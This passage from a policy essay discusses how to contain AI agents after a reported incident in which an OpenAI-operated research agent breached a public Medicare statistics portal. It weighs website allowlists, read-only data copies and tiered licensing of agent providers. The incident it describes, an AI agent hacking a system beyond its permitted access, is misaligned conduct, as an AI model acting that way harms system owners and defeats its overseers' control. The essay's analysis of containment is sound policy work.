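A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because a public statistics portal is an obvious source for research on medical spending and would probably have been on the list. A stronger barrier would be to have ordinary software download the public data and give the agent a copy. The agent could then read the statistics without being able to send anything to the portal. But it would be less useful, because it couldn't follow an unexpected lead to a new source until someone added that source.

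This approach would put many useful agents in Tier 3, since the best models are good at hacking and many tasks need a browser. Small businesses couldn't afford to meet the Tier 3 requirements on their own, but they could rent agents from a licensed provider that runs the agents' computers, controls their connections and spreads the cost over many customers. The provider would need a licence for its own internal agents too. OpenAI both developed and operated the agent that breached the portal, so a licence only for agents sold to customers wouldn't have covered it.

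Even good containment will sometimes fail. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so a type of failure that is very unlikely in any one run could still happen several times a year. PM&C expects more such incidents and advises government agencies to replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet. Owners of vulnerable systems would need to take these steps even under a strict licensing scheme, because criminals and unlicensed operators can send agents to the same websites.
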